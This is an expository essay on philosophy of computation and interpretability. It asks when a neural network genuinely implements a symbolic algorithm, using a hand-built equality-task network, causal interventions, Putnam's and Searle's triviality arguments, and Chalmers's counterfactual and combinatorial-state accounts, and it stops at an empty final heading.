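# When a neural network implements a symbolic reasoner and when it can only be described as one

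## What is claimed when a network is said to contain a reasoner

Artificial neural networks are computer programs that turn an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. An automatic training procedure sets the numbers they multiply by, so nobody writes down in advance the steps a trained network follows to reach its answers. Researchers who look inside such networks still often report finding an algorithm, a reasoner or a model of the world. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* that one small network "truly implements a symbolic, tree-structured algorithm".

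The claim that a network contains a reasoner raises the older question of what must be true of a physical system, such as a computer chip or a brain, for it to carry out an algorithm, which is an abstract object. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* treats this as the problem of computational implementation, and "implementation" is the usual word for the relation between a physical system and a computation it carries out. Some philosophers have argued that on a loose standard nearly every complex system implements nearly every computation, in which case finding an algorithm in a network would not be a discovery. Calling the reasoner "symbolic" adds the requirement that it reach conclusions by applying general rules to structured representations whose parts it can swap and reuse.

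### A puzzle with an obvious algorithm

A task from comparative psychology makes the question concrete. An experimenter shows two pairs of items, and the subject has to say whether both pairs have the same relation, either "same" or "different". The answer is yes for two triangles followed by two squares, because the items match in both pairs. The answer is also yes for a triangle and a square followed by a star and a circle, because the items match in neither pair. The answer is no for two triangles followed by a triangle and a square, because the items match only in the first pair.

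This is the hierarchical equality task. The psychologist David Premack introduced a well-known version in 1983 (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025, *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*). Humans and chimpanzees succeed at it, but pigeons have not been shown to. Some researchers held that only a symbolic architecture could solve it.

There is an obvious way to do it. Call the four items A1, A2, A3 and A4, and make three checks:

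- B1 is 1 if A1 and A2 are the same, and 0 otherwise.
- B2 is 1 if A3 and A4 are the same, and 0 otherwise.
- C is 1 if B1 and B2 are the same, and 0 otherwise.

If the input is triangle, triangle, triangle, square, the first pair matches, so B1 is 1, and the second does not, so B2 is 0. C compares these two values and outputs 0, meaning no, because they differ. C has access only to B1 and B2, not to the shapes. The circuit therefore performs the same operation three times, twice on shapes and once on the results. *Relational reasoning and generalization using non-symbolic neural networks* (2020) builds this repetition into its network by training it on simple same-or-different judgements and then using the same learned weights for all three comparisons.

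With three shapes there are 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 possible inputs, so a lookup table with 81 rows can give the same response as the circuit to every input. Someone who saw only the responses could not tell the two apart. But nothing in the table corresponds to the verdict "the second pair matches", and if the experimenter adds a fourth shape, the table has no rows for inputs that contain it.

### The same puzzle in a network

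A neural network takes in its input as a list of numbers, and each layer computes a new list from the previous one. Each number in the new list is a weighted sum of the old ones, usually followed by a simple rule, such as replacing negative results with zero. After training, the weights are the same for every input, but the intermediate lists, which researchers call hidden states or activations, change with the input. A large language model has billions of weights and more elaborate layers, but it also passes hidden states from layer to layer.

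Geiger, Harding and Icard wrote out the weights of a network that solves the puzzle and is small enough to follow on paper. It is a reduced version of a hand-built network in Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), *Causal Abstraction*. Write triangle as 1 and square as 0, so that the input above becomes (1, 1, 1, 0). The first hidden layer has four units, each holding a single number. They compute A1 − A2, A2 − A1, A3 − A4 and A4 − A3, and any negative result becomes zero, which here gives (0, 0, 1, 0). Adding the first two units gives the gap within the first pair, p = 0, and adding the last two gives the gap within the second, q = 1. The remaining layers combine these gaps into one number:

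output = |p − q| − 0.99 × (p + q), or zero if that is negative.

For this input the output is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01. A positive output means no and an output of zero means yes, so the network gives the right answer. No unit is labeled B2, but the third and fourth units are equal exactly when the second pair matches, so one can determine B2 by checking whether they are equal.

### Function, algorithm and representation

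Three claims about this network are easy to confuse. The first is about the function it computes, or which output it gives for each input. With only triangles and squares, there are sixteen possible inputs. The circuit, the lookup table and the network give the same output for each of them, so they compute the same function.

A claim about the algorithm concerns the steps between input and output, and the table's steps differ from those of the other two. The distinction between function and algorithm matters in practice. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that two models with identical behaviour may run radically different computations, and one may use features that carry over to new cases while the other relies on a brittle shortcut.

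The third claim is that some internal state represents something. B2, for example, is naturally read as meaning "these two items are the same". Geiger, Harding and Icard adopt three conditions for such a reading: the state must carry information about what it represents, the system must use that information for the task, and the state must be able to be wrong. B2 meets all three. Its value tracks whether the second pair matches, the final answer depends on it, and forcing it to 0 while the items match makes both B2 and the answer wrong.

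The phrase "world model" belongs to this third family. It refers to an internal structure whose states stand for states of some domain and change as that domain changes. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner whose network receives camera images and drives the motors. The network contains a world model, roughly, if some simple function of its hidden state gives the robot's position on a floor plan, and if the motor commands depend on the room through that position. Perfect performance is not enough on their account, since they see no use in saying that a program has a model of tic-tac-toe if it predicts every next board from a table of move sequences. Their definition also does not require the network to be able to work out what would happen after an action, so a network could have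 a world model in this sense and do very little reasoning.

Cognitive scientists draw a similar division, following the neuroscientist David Marr. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models. Marr's computational level concerns the problem a system solves and the ideal solution to it. His algorithmic level covers the representations and procedures that approximate that solution, including what the system's states stand for. His implementation level concerns the physical parts that realise these representations and procedures, so he uses "implementation" more narrowly than the philosophers do.

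The division matters for the word "reasoner" because a symbolic description can be right at one level and wrong at another. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) argues that because modern networks learn to approximate symbolic systems such as computer code and mathematics, symbols belong in an account of the problem the networks solve, even if the procedure inside them is not symbolic.

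### Mappings, causal models and interventions

The claim that the hand-built network implements the circuit requires a mapping, which is a rule that assigns states of the system to states of the computation. The rule "B2 is 1 when the third and fourth units are equal" is part of such a mapping. Having a mapping is a weak requirement on its own, because with enough freedom in choosing the rule, almost any system can be matched to almost any computation. Most accounts therefore also require that the mapping would still have held if events had gone differently.

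Causal models make that requirement precise. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a function that determines its value from the values of other variables. The circuit is a causal model with seven variables. The network is also a causal model, with its units as the variables and its weights supplying the functions. An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value, overriding the function that normally determines it, and leaves the other functions unchanged.

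Suppose the input is again triangle, triangle, triangle, square, and someone sets B2 to 1 by hand. In the circuit, C compares 1 with 1, and the answer flips from no to yes. The matching intervention on the network sets the third and fourth units to (0, 0), the values they take when the second pair is two triangles. Both gaps are zero, so the output is zero and the network's answer also flips to yes. The circuit correctly predicts what the network does in a state that no ordinary run on this input would produce. The same test cannot be run on the lookup table. Its rows can be edited, but there is no part of it where an edit would amount to changing the verdict on the second pair.

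Agreement of this kind is evidence, though many researchers do not consider it proof. According to *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), alignment with a proposed algorithm is necessary but not sufficient for a model to implement it. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about what else to require.

### Computing and being simulated

A program can reproduce a system's behavior even if the system itself computes nothing. Meteorologists simulate storms on computers, and nobody concludes that a storm is solving equations. The Stanford Encyclopedia makes the same point about rocks, rivers and planetary systems.

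A neural network certainly computes, and anyone with access to its weights can list every multiplication. The open question is whether the network's arithmetic also carries out some shorter algorithm, such as the three checks. A researcher could write a ten-line program that gives the same answers as a trained network on every input tried so far. That program would simulate the network, as the weather model simulates the storm. The claim that the network itself runs those ten lines goes further, because it is about how the network produces its answers.

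### What an algorithm predicts that a track record does not

Whether a network contains a reasoner matters even when its answers are right, because people mostly want to know about answers they have not yet seen. Geiger, Harding and Icard imagine a child who succeeds at the puzzle with shapes and smiling or frowning faces. If the child is making the three checks, she should also succeed when the second pair consists of arrows pointing up or down, provided she can tell the arrows apart. A summary of her past answers contains no arrows, so it gives no basis for predicting how she will do with them.

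The hand-built network shows the same thing in numbers. On (5, 5, 7, 3), none of which appeared among the original inputs, the gaps are 0 and 4, the output is 4 − 3.96 = 0.04, and the network correctly answers no. The weights can also be used to find where the description fails. On (200, 0, 1, 0) neither pair matches, so the answer should be yes, but the output is 199 − 0.99 × 201 = 0.01, which means no. The units still correctly detect that each pair differs, but the third check fails, as it does whenever both pairs differ and one gap is more than 199 times the other. A perfect score on all sixteen original inputs would not reveal this failure.

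Ku and colleagues describe tests in which GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023, counted the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but only 17% of the time when the answer was 29, presumably because 30 is more common in written text. A procedure that adds one for each letter should be about equally accurate on both. Someone who saw the model count to 30 correctly and inferred that it was using this procedure would have wrongly expected it to do well on 29.

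There is some direct evidence that knowing a model's internal steps improves such forecasts. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict when a language model would answer correctly on altered versions of five tasks. One task was to say whether a price lay between two bounds, and the altered version replaced the dollar sign with a lira sign. Their better method took intermediate variables already located on familiar inputs and checked whether they had the same role on the new ones. It improved on earlier methods by an average of 13.84% in AUC-ROC, a score for how well a predictor ranks right answers above wrong ones. This result supports the link between mechanism and prediction. It is weaker support for the idea that the models run complete algorithms, because researchers had identified only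 part of the mechanism for the more open-ended tasks.

Nobody designed a trained network around B1 and B2, so researchers have to look for such steps. Mathematicians prove theorems about which mappings between networks and algorithms exist. Behavioural tests compare a network's answers, especially its errors, with those an algorithm would give. To find out whether a hidden state carries the value of something like B2, researchers train a small model, called a probe, to read that value out. They also intervene by overwriting part of the hidden state to see whether the answer changes as the algorithm predicts. In small networks, they can sometimes work out from the weights what every part does, as with the hand-built one above. Researchers use many of the same methods to study large language models, which are far too big for anyone to read in full.

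## The argument that every system implements every computation

To find B2 in the hand-built network, one needs a rule for reading its value off the third and fourth units. The simplest account of implementation requires such a rule and very little else. It goes back to papers that the American philosopher Hilary Putnam wrote in the 1960s, and philosophers now call it the simple mapping account. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy formulates it, a physical system S performs a computation C just in case:

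- there is a mapping from the physical states of S to the states of C, and
- for every step in C from one state to another, if S is in a physical state that maps onto the first, S then goes into a physical state that maps onto the second.

Physical systems usually have a continuum of states, while computations have a small number, so the mapping usually assigns many physical states to each computational state. The second condition concerns only what S actually does, so if S never enters a state that maps onto some state of C, it automatically meets the condition for that state.

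The account is appealing because it starts from the mathematical theory of computation and adds no substantial assumptions, as Schweizer (2019) points out in *Triviality Arguments Reconsidered*. It also allows a human, a Martian and a robot to run the same program on very different hardware.

But suitable mappings are easy to find. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a rock that warms in the morning sun from temperature T to T+1, T+2 and T+3. If we map T and T+2 to 0, and T+1 and T+3 to 1, the rock goes through the sequence 0101, which a NOT gate produces when its output feeds back into its input. On the simple mapping account, the rock has implemented that gate.

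### Putnam's proof

Putnam generalised this trick in an appendix to his 1988 book *Representation and Reality*. His theorem was that "every ordinary open system is a realization of every abstract finite automaton". An open system is one that its surroundings can affect, such as any everyday object. A finite automaton is an abstract machine with a finite list of states and a rule that gives the next state. The main proof covers automata that take no input, so each state always leads to the same next state.

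Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, works through the proof with a rock as the system. The period runs from 12:00 to 12:07, and the automaton alternates between two states, A and B. In seven steps it goes through ABABABA, so the proof needs a mapping under which the rock goes through the same sequence.

Putnam's proof starts from the assumption that an ordinary system, such as the rock, is never in the same total state twice. A total state is the system's complete physical condition at a moment. Putnam assumed that it never repeats because radiation and gravity from natural clocks constantly reach the system and leave it slightly different. Chalmers doubts that this always holds, since signals from several sources might cancel out. He grants it anyway, because a proof that covered only systems that never repeat a total state would still be a strong result.

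Next, we divide the period into seven one-minute intervals. We define s1 as the set of all total states that the rock passes through from 12:00 up to, but not including, 12:01. We define s2 the same way for the next minute, and so on up to s7. The rock is in exactly one of these interval states at any time.

Now group the odd intervals and the even ones. The rock is in state a if it is in s1, s3, s5 or s7, and in state b if it is in s2, s4 or s6. Map a onto A and b onto B:

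| Minute starting at | 12:00 | 12:01 | 12:02 | 12:03 | 12:04 | 12:05 | 12:06 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval state | s1 | s2 | s3 | s4 | s5 | s6 | s7 |
| Grouped state | a | b | a | b | a | b | a |
| Automaton | A | B | A | B | A | B | A |

Throughout the run, a minute in a leads to a minute in b, and a minute in b leads to a minute in a. The rock therefore meets both conditions of the simple mapping account. The assumption about total states ensures that a and b do not overlap. If the rock's total state at 12:00:30 recurred at 12:01:30, that state would belong to both a and b, and the mapping would have to send it to both A and B.

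The same method works for automata with more than two states. If the automaton cycles through P, Q and R, we can group s1, s4 and s7 as P, s2 and s5 as Q, and s3 and s6 as R. For a longer computation, we can divide the period into more intervals. In *The Multiple-Computations Theorem and the Physics of Singling Out a Computation*, Hemmo and Shenker (2022) label a run of eight physical states 10101010, then label the same run 11110000. A two-state automaton without input couldn't produce the second sequence, since 1 is followed sometimes by 1 and sometimes by 0, but a larger automaton that displays a symbol in each state could. Because a physical system's states form a continuum, we can divide them up in infinitely many ways and so find infinitely many computations.

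### The limits of the theorem

The proof matches the rock to one finite run of the automaton. Chalmers calls such a run a trace, the series of states a machine happens to go through on one occasion. Suppose the automaton also had states C and D, with a rule that C leads to D, but never reached them between 12:00 and 12:07. Putnam's construction would assign no physical states to C or D, so it would leave out that part of the machine.

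The construction also requires writing the mapping after the fact. The sets s1 to s7 consist of the total states the rock went through, so nobody could list them before 12:07, and they can't be used to predict what the rock will do at 12:08. The philosopher Jack Copeland objected to this in 1996. He argued that in a genuine case, one first settles how physical states correspond to computational ones and then uses the computation to work out what the system will do next, whereas the person who constructs Putnam's mapping has already worked that out.

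Putnam accepted that a rock does not implement every automaton with inputs and outputs, because a system must at least be able to receive the inputs and produce the outputs. But he argued that any system with the right input-output behaviour implements every automaton with that behaviour. Chalmers illustrates this claim with two machines. The first outputs zero whatever number it receives. The second works out at length whether the number is prime, then outputs zero either way. If Putnam is right, anything that implements the first machine also implements the second.

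These limits do not solve the problem. Chalmers himself showed that some of them do not apply to a system with a few simple extra parts, such as a reliable clock.

### Why "unnatural" is not yet a reply

Chalmers thinks that Putnam's argument fails, but he does not rely on many people's first objection, that a is not a real state of the rock. This objection is that a groups the rock's conditions during four separate minutes, which need have nothing in common except being on the same list. He argues that there does not seem to be an objective line between natural and unnatural states, and that the objection needs one if having a mind is to be an objective matter. He also rejects the related complaint that Putnam's states change with time, because each of the sets s1 to s7 has fixed members and the clock times serve only to pick them out.

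Ordinary computing also groups unlike things together. *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (Searle, 1990) cites Ned Block's example of logic gates that use two voltage levels for 1 and 0, and equivalent gates made from cats, mice and cheese. The hand-built network is a closer example. With only triangles and squares as inputs, B2 is 0 when the third and fourth units hold either (1, 0) or (0, 1), so "B2 is 0" is an either-or state too. A ban on such groupings would rule out the rock's mapping, but it would also rule out the mapping that correctly predicted how changing B2 would affect the network.

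Hemmo and Shenker go further than Chalmers and argue that physics does not favour any one grouping. One exact microscopic state of a gas belongs to many groups, because states can be sorted by volume, by how the energy is spread among the particles, or in other ways. People notice the groupings that their senses and instruments respond to, but on this view the others are just as real. Someone who finds this too sweeping still has to explain why B2's grouping is acceptable and the rock's is not. Some philosophers have tried, for instance by requiring that the grouped states resemble one another physically.

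### Hinckfuss's pail and Searle's wall

Putnam gave the first rigorous argument of this kind, but Ian Hinckfuss had suggested something similar in the 1970s, which William Lycan discussed in print in 1981. Hinckfuss imagined a pail of water in which so much happens at the microscopic scale that it might, "simply by chance", run a human being's program for a short time. This is much weaker than Putnam's theorem, because it describes only a brief possibility and depends on there being enough microscopic activity in the water, whereas Putnam's construction works for any object that never repeats a total state.

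In the best-known version of the argument, Searle claimed that the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word processor, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules is "isomorphic with the formal structure of Wordstar", meaning that the two match part for part. He claimed that a big enough wall would be running every program, including any program that a brain runs.

Searle did not prove this. Shagrir recounts in *The Nature of Physical Computation* (2022) that Copeland later supplied a proof, which assumes that a register, one of the machine's memory slots, can occupy different parts of the wall at different times. Shagrir also notes that Putnam's mapping uses the state of the whole object, while Searle and Copeland match separate parts of the object to parts of the machine. Searle's claim therefore concerns a more structured computation, but it needs a large and complex object.

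Putnam and Searle also used their results differently. Putnam used his against functionalism, a theory he had proposed in the 1960s. The computational version of functionalism holds that to have a mind is to implement the right automaton. But if a rock implements every automaton, it implements that one too, and the theory implies that the rock has a mind. Putnam wrote that the difficulty with organisms is not that they lack functional organizations "but that they have too many". He also concluded from his result about inputs and outputs that if behaving like an automaton is enough to implement it, functionalism turns into behaviourism, the view that having a mind is only a matter of behaving in certain ways.

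This argument requires the premise that implementing the right computation is enough to have a mind. Schweizer rejects that premise and keeps the simple mapping account. Curtis-Trudel (2024), in *Computation in Context*, argues that particular claims about implementation can be informative even if every system implements every computation.

Searle thought that a tighter definition of computation, for instance one that required causal relations between program states, could probably avoid the result that the wall runs every program. But he saw a deeper problem that this would not solve: a physical state counts as a 0, a 1 or any other symbol only if someone treats it as one. He compared computers to chairs. Explorers might find rocks shaped like chairs, but an object functions as a chair only if someone uses or regards it as one. The users of an ordinary computer supply the interpretation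 its states need. A brain has no user, so he concluded that nobody could discover that it is a digital computer.

A definition that defeats Putnam's proof is therefore not yet an answer to Searle. But Searle accepted that scientists might find a pattern of events in his brain that matched the workings of vi, a text-editing program. He denied only that the pattern would amount to computation without an interpreter. Such a pattern may be all someone needs to predict how a neural network will behave.

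### Labelling a network's activations

If the simple mapping account were right, claims about algorithms would lose most of their content. Computer scientists work hard to replace slow algorithms with fast ones, but Shagrir points out that a rock would already be running both. Chrisley (1995) notes in *Why Everything Doesn't Realize Every Computation* that Putnam's theorem also implies that a computational description tells us nothing about the nature of the system it describes.

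The same argument applies to the claim that a network contains a reasoner. Suppose a researcher records a language model's hidden states while it writes seven words, and no two states are identical. The researcher can label the first "reads the premises", the second "applies the first rule", and so on through seven steps of any logical proof. If the proof procedure returns to an earlier state, two hidden states get the same label, just as s1 and s3 did. The recording then counts as a run of that procedure. With different labels, it would also count as seven steps of a chess program. The labeling doesn't depend on what the seven words are about, so they could be a line from a recipe.

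The hand-built network shows what happens when there are many runs to label. Suppose a rival circuit compares different pairs. D1 is 1 if A1 and A3 are the same, D2 is 1 if A2 and A4 are the same, and the answer is yes if D1 and D2 are equal. With only triangles and squares, this circuit gives the same answers as the original on all sixteen inputs. When the input is triangle, triangle, triangle, square, encoded as (1, 1, 1, 0), D1 is 1, D2 is 0 and the answer is no. The network's first hidden layer holds (0, 0, 1, 0) on this input, and if one labels that state "D1 is 1, D2 is 0", the network has implemented the rival circuit on this run alone.

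The label fails on another input, (0, 0, 1, 0). The hidden layer again holds (0, 0, 1, 0), but now D1 is 0 and D2 is 1, so one hidden state would need two labels. A repeated total state would cause the same problem for the rock, and a corresponding theorem for networks has to assume that different inputs produce different hidden states. The simple mapping account allows an easy fix, which is to count the input units as part of the network's state. Each of the sixteen inputs then has its own state, each state can have its own label, and the network implements both circuits.

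The two circuits disagree once there is a third shape. If the input is triangle, square, triangle, star, neither of the original pairs matches, so the original circuit answers yes. In the rival circuit, the first and third items match but the second and fourth do not, so it answers no. With star written as 2, the input is (1, 0, 1, 2), both gaps are 1, and the network outputs zero, which means yes. The rival labels fitted every run on the sixteen original inputs, but the rival circuit predicts the wrong answer for this new one.

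## Causal and counterfactual standards

A natural way to exclude labels like those for the rival circuit is to accept a mapping only if the mapped transitions would also occur from states and inputs that did not arise. Philosophers call this counterfactual support.

Chalmers makes a causal and counterfactual requirement part of the definition of implementation. On the simple mapping account, "if the system is in state p, it goes into state q" only summarises what the system did during a certain period. Chalmers requires what he calls a strong conditional, meaning that being in p causes the system to go into q, and would do so however the system had come to be in p. Every rule of the automaton must have such a conditional, including rules for states that it never reaches.

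### Two gaps in Putnam's proof

Putnam's rock does not meet this standard even for the transitions it actually made. State a covers the rock's exact conditions during alternate minutes, and those conditions depended on the surroundings. If a cloud had passed over at 12:03, the rock might have gone into a condition that belonged to neither a nor b. Putnam argued that the transitions were causal because a mathematically omniscient being who knew the rock's state in one minute could work out its state in the next. But this being would also need to know what reaches the rock from outside during the next minute. Chalmers objects to using this information, because the earlier state is supposed to be enough to bring about the later one.

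Putnam's mapping also leaves out the states that the automaton never reached, such as C and D. We could label an unused state of the rock as C, but we would have no reason to expect it to lead to a state that counts as D.

Putnam answered critics who appealed to counterfactuals by arguing that such claims depend on how similar other possible worlds are to the actual one, and that this similarity is vaguer than the notion the claims are supposed to explain. Chalmers replies that his conditionals don't compare possible worlds. They resemble the law of gravity, which holds in all circumstances and would not be a law if it held only from 12:00 to 12:07 today.

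Sprevak (2012) writes in *Three Challenges to Chalmers on Computational Implementation* that philosophers generally thought counterfactuals decisively answered the triviality arguments. Chalmers thought so too, until he found a way to repair Putnam's proof.

### A clock and a dial

The repaired proof applies to any object that contains a clock and a dial. A clock is a part that goes through a series of different states whatever happens around it. A dial is a part that has as many settings as we need and stays at whichever one it is in. Chalmers thinks that most physical systems contain both, and one can put a wristwatch inside any object that doesn't.

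Write [i, j] for the state in which the clock is at i and the dial is at j. Since the clock always advances and the dial never moves by itself, [1, 1] leads to [2, 1] and then to [3, 1], while [1, 2] leads to [2, 2]. Now take an automaton with four states and the rules A → B, B → A, C → D and D → A. Suppose the dial is actually at 1. We label the states along that row A, B, A, B, as Putnam would. C and D have not come up, so we start the row for the dial's second setting at C and follow the rules from there:

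| | Clock at 1 | Clock at 2 | Clock at 3 | Clock at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dial at 1 | A | B | A | B |
| Dial at 2 | C | D | A | B |

A corresponds to the group [1, 1], [3, 1] and [3, 2], and D to [2, 2] alone. In both rows, each label is followed by the one the rules require. The object never enters the second row, but the conditionals about that row are true. If the dial had been at 2, the object would have gone from C to D and then to A. An automaton with more unvisited states may need more dial settings. The last column has no successors, so Chalmers assumes a clock that never runs out of states.

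Every system with a clock and a dial therefore implements every automaton that takes no input. Chalmers concludes that these automata are too simple to describe a mind, because without inputs they can only follow fixed sequences of states that end in loops.

### Automata with inputs

When an automaton takes inputs, its next state depends on both its current state and the input, so there is a conditional for every pair of state and input. A clock and a dial can't satisfy these conditionals, because they enter the same next state whatever the input. Regrouping the states often fails too, because two different histories can lead to the same physical state but require different labels. For example, the rival circuit required two labels for one hidden state of the hand-built network.

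An input memory, a part that goes into a different state for every possible sequence of inputs, for instance by keeping a list of them, removes the obstacle. Counting the input units as part of the network's state, which rescued the rival labels, has the same effect. Chalmers proves that a system with an input memory and a dial implements every finite automaton with the same input-output behaviour. If we add these two parts to a machine that outputs zero for every number, it also implements a machine that tests each number for primality before outputting zero.

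The equality puzzle shows how little this requires. One automaton reads the four shapes one at a time and, after two, is in either the state "first pair matched" or the state "first pair differed". A lookup table instead stores the shapes as they arrive and, after the fourth, finds the row with the answer. With three kinds of shape, the table has nine possible records after two shapes. We can group the three with matching shapes as "first pair matched" and the other six as "first pair differed". If we group the later records in the same way, every transition of the automaton holds for every input. The table therefore implements an automaton that compares pairs, although it only stores shapes and looks up rows.

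### Combinatorial-state automata

Chalmers calls this result counterintuitive, and he traces it to the fact that the states of a finite automaton have no parts. A computer or a brain has many parts that affect one another. He therefore introduces the combinatorial-state automaton, whose state is a list of components [S1, S2, ..., Sn]. Each component has a finite number of possible values and its own rule, which gives its next value from the whole current list and the input. A physical system implements such an automaton if:

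- each component corresponds to a separate region of the system, and
- for every combination of component values and inputs, being in the matching physical state causes every region to go into the state that its rule requires, and causes the right output.

The circuit with the three checks can be described in this way, with B1 and B2 as components. In the hand-built network, the first two hidden units are the region for B1 and the last two are the region for B2. With triangles and squares as inputs, each pair of units can hold (0, 0), (1, 0) or (0, 1), which makes nine combinations. The network gives the same answer as the circuit for all nine.

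Now suppose we add four hidden units that hold copies of the inputs and have no outgoing connections. These copies are an input memory, so on the looser standard the network implements the rival circuit. On the new standard, D2 needs its own region, and the obvious choice is the copies of A2 and A4. Changing the copy of A4 changes D2, so the answer should change as well, but it does not, because the network computes its answer from the original hidden units.

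Chalmers considers whether giving every region its own input memory would get around the requirement. This fails because each region's next state would be the same whatever the other regions held, whereas the rules of most automata make the components depend on one another. To make the labels work for every combination, each region would have to store the contents of all the regions at every step. With three regions, the records triple in length at each step, and after 100 steps they are about 5 × 10^47 times as long as at the start. Chalmers concludes that probably no physically possible system could do this. He still thinks his definition should exclude such systems, perhaps by requiring a uniform causal mechanism behind each transition, but he leaves the details open.

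Researchers who compare neural networks with algorithms use a modern form of this standard, causal abstraction, which tests the conditionals by intervening on the network.

### Objections to Chalmers's account

Brown (2012), in *Combinatorial-state automata and models of computation*, argues that these automata do not represent algorithms clearly. Each component's rule can be any function of the whole list, so a combinatorial-state automaton can perform any computation in one step. For example, a rule could take the four shapes in the list and give the final answer directly, leaving out B1 and B2. Brown adds that without further restrictions the automata can even "compute" functions that no algorithm computes. That problem does not arise in the finite case, which Chalmers develops, because a rule with finitely many cases can always be written as a table. Chalmers also allows for automata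 in which each component depends on only a few others, as in a Turing machine, and this restriction would exclude many one-step shortcuts.

Brown also suggests that finite combinatorial-state automata without inputs have trivial implementations, much like those Chalmers wanted to avoid. This matters to Chalmers because he uses such automata to describe the mind of a person who can neither sense nor move. But Chalmers's argument about growing records does not depend on inputs, so it seems to count against trivial implementations here too, at least if the conditionals must hold for every combination of physical states.

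In the first of his three criticisms, Sprevak disputes Chalmers's claim that one can redescribe any kind of computer as a combinatorial-state automaton and so get a general theory of implementation. A Turing machine, for instance, has a head that reads and writes symbols on a tape. To get from square 1 to square 15,000, the head has to pass over all the squares in between. In a combinatorial-state automaton, the head and the squares are all just components, and any component can depend directly on any other. So the translation keeps the machine's behaviour but loses part of its method. One could add the missing distinctions to the automaton, but other kinds of computer would need different and sometimes incompatible additions.

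Sprevak also asks what the mapping relation is. An account of computation meant to help explain minds can't rely on a relation that depends on minds. A relation to abstract objects also seems to require that such objects exist. Other sciences map mathematics onto physical things too, so this worry is not specific to Chalmers, but Sprevak does not think that makes it less serious.

His third criticism is that the account does not block triviality. We can turn any list of values into a single number by using the values as exponents of successive primes. If B1 is 0 and B2 is 1, the number is 2^0 × 3^1 = 3. An automaton whose states are these numbers has the same transitions as the one whose states are lists, so the account can block triviality only by requiring that the components correspond to independent parts of the system. Sprevak argues that separate regions are not necessary for independence,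 since radio signals at different frequencies can carry different values through the same space. He also argues that separate regions are not sufficient. If we divide a rock into neighbouring regions, apply Putnam's construction to each, and count what happens at their shared borders as inputs and outputs, the regions go through the steps of any combinatorial-state automaton we choose.

Sprevak says it would not be hard to make these transitions support counterfactuals, but he does not show how, and any construction would have to avoid Chalmers's problem of growing records. Sprevak's point about location is harder to answer. Chalmers himself had noted that a computer can move a stored value to another part of memory during a computation. Trained networks raise a similar difficulty, because several variables may be spread over the same units.

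Godfrey-Smith's 2009 article on triviality arguments, which he summarises in *Online Papers*, examines and extends arguments that functional descriptions of the mind either apply trivially to any complex system or amount to descriptions of behaviour. He thinks functionalists can resist these arguments, but only if they revise some popular views about the autonomy of functional description. Chalmers responded that his own requirement is stricter than Godfrey-Smith had assumed, because every physical state grouped under one component's value has to work with every physical state grouped under the others' values. Godfrey-Smith thinks this is too strict. Parts of a system change as it ages, and the system would have to work properly with one part as it was early in life and the rest as they were late in life. He would instead require the parts to be independent and group only physically similar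 states.

### One system with two computations

Requiring grouped states to be similar would not make the computation unique. Shagrir's *Computation, implementation, cognition* describes a gate that receives two voltages and outputs one. A voltage is low below 2.5 volts, medium between 2.5 and 5, and high above 5. The gate's output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise.

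| Inputs | Output | If only high counts as 1 | If medium and high count as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| low, medium | medium | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| low, high | medium | 0, 1 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| medium, medium | medium | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| medium, high | medium | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |

The third column shows an AND gate, which outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1. The fourth shows an OR gate, which outputs 1 if at least one input is 1. Both mappings hold for every possible input, and both group neighbouring voltages. Shagrir also describes a gate that computes AND on either reading. If the two kinds of gate alternate in a chain of four, the chain computes AND four times on one reading and AND, OR, AND, OR on the other. He argues that one could build much larger systems this way, each implementing two equally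 complex automata.

Matthias Scheutz had proposed a stricter account in 2001, in which an established physical theory, such as circuit theory, determines how to group a system's states. The system then implements only automata no more complex than the one that captures its whole causal structure under that grouping. For Shagrir's gate, that automaton has three values. But anything that implements it also implements AND and OR, so Shagrir concludes that Scheutz's account still allows both.

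Chalmers accepts that one system can implement several automata, and compares this to a computer running two programs at once. If implementing the right automaton is enough to have a mind, he is willing to say that one physical object could have two minds. Shagrir rejects the premise that implementation is enough. In *Can a Brain Possess Two Minds* (2012), he argues that the possibility of two minds in one brain creates problems about knowledge and undermines the assumption that mental states depend on physical ones. Claims about neural networks don't need the premise about minds, but Shagrir's gate still shows that evidence for one algorithm need not exclude another, even when every conditional holds.

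### Causal, counterfactual and dispositional accounts

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three ways to strengthen the simple mapping account. Copeland and Michael Rescorla require the right counterfactuals to hold. Chalmers and Scheutz require the earlier physical state to cause the later one. Colin Klein requires the system to have a disposition to go from one to the other, as glass has a disposition to break. All three accounts exclude the rock that warms in the morning sun, because the sun causes the change and the same rock at the same temperature might cool in the evening.

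The counterfactual and dispositional tests can disagree if a rock's heating is reliable. Suppose that a lamp warms the rock by exactly one degree every minute, whatever its temperature, and never fails, and that we map even temperatures to 0 and odd ones to 1. The counterfactuals hold, since a rock in either state would change to the other. But the rock has no disposition of its own to get warmer, so it fails the dispositional test, although the rock and lamp together might pass.

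Whether the causal standard is met depends on what counts as a cause. The encyclopedia excludes the original rock on the grounds that the sun, rather than the rock's earlier temperature, produced its later temperature, and the same could be said of the lamp. But a rock that starts one degree warmer also ends up one degree warmer, and on some theories of causation that makes the earlier temperature a cause.

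### Parts that stay idle

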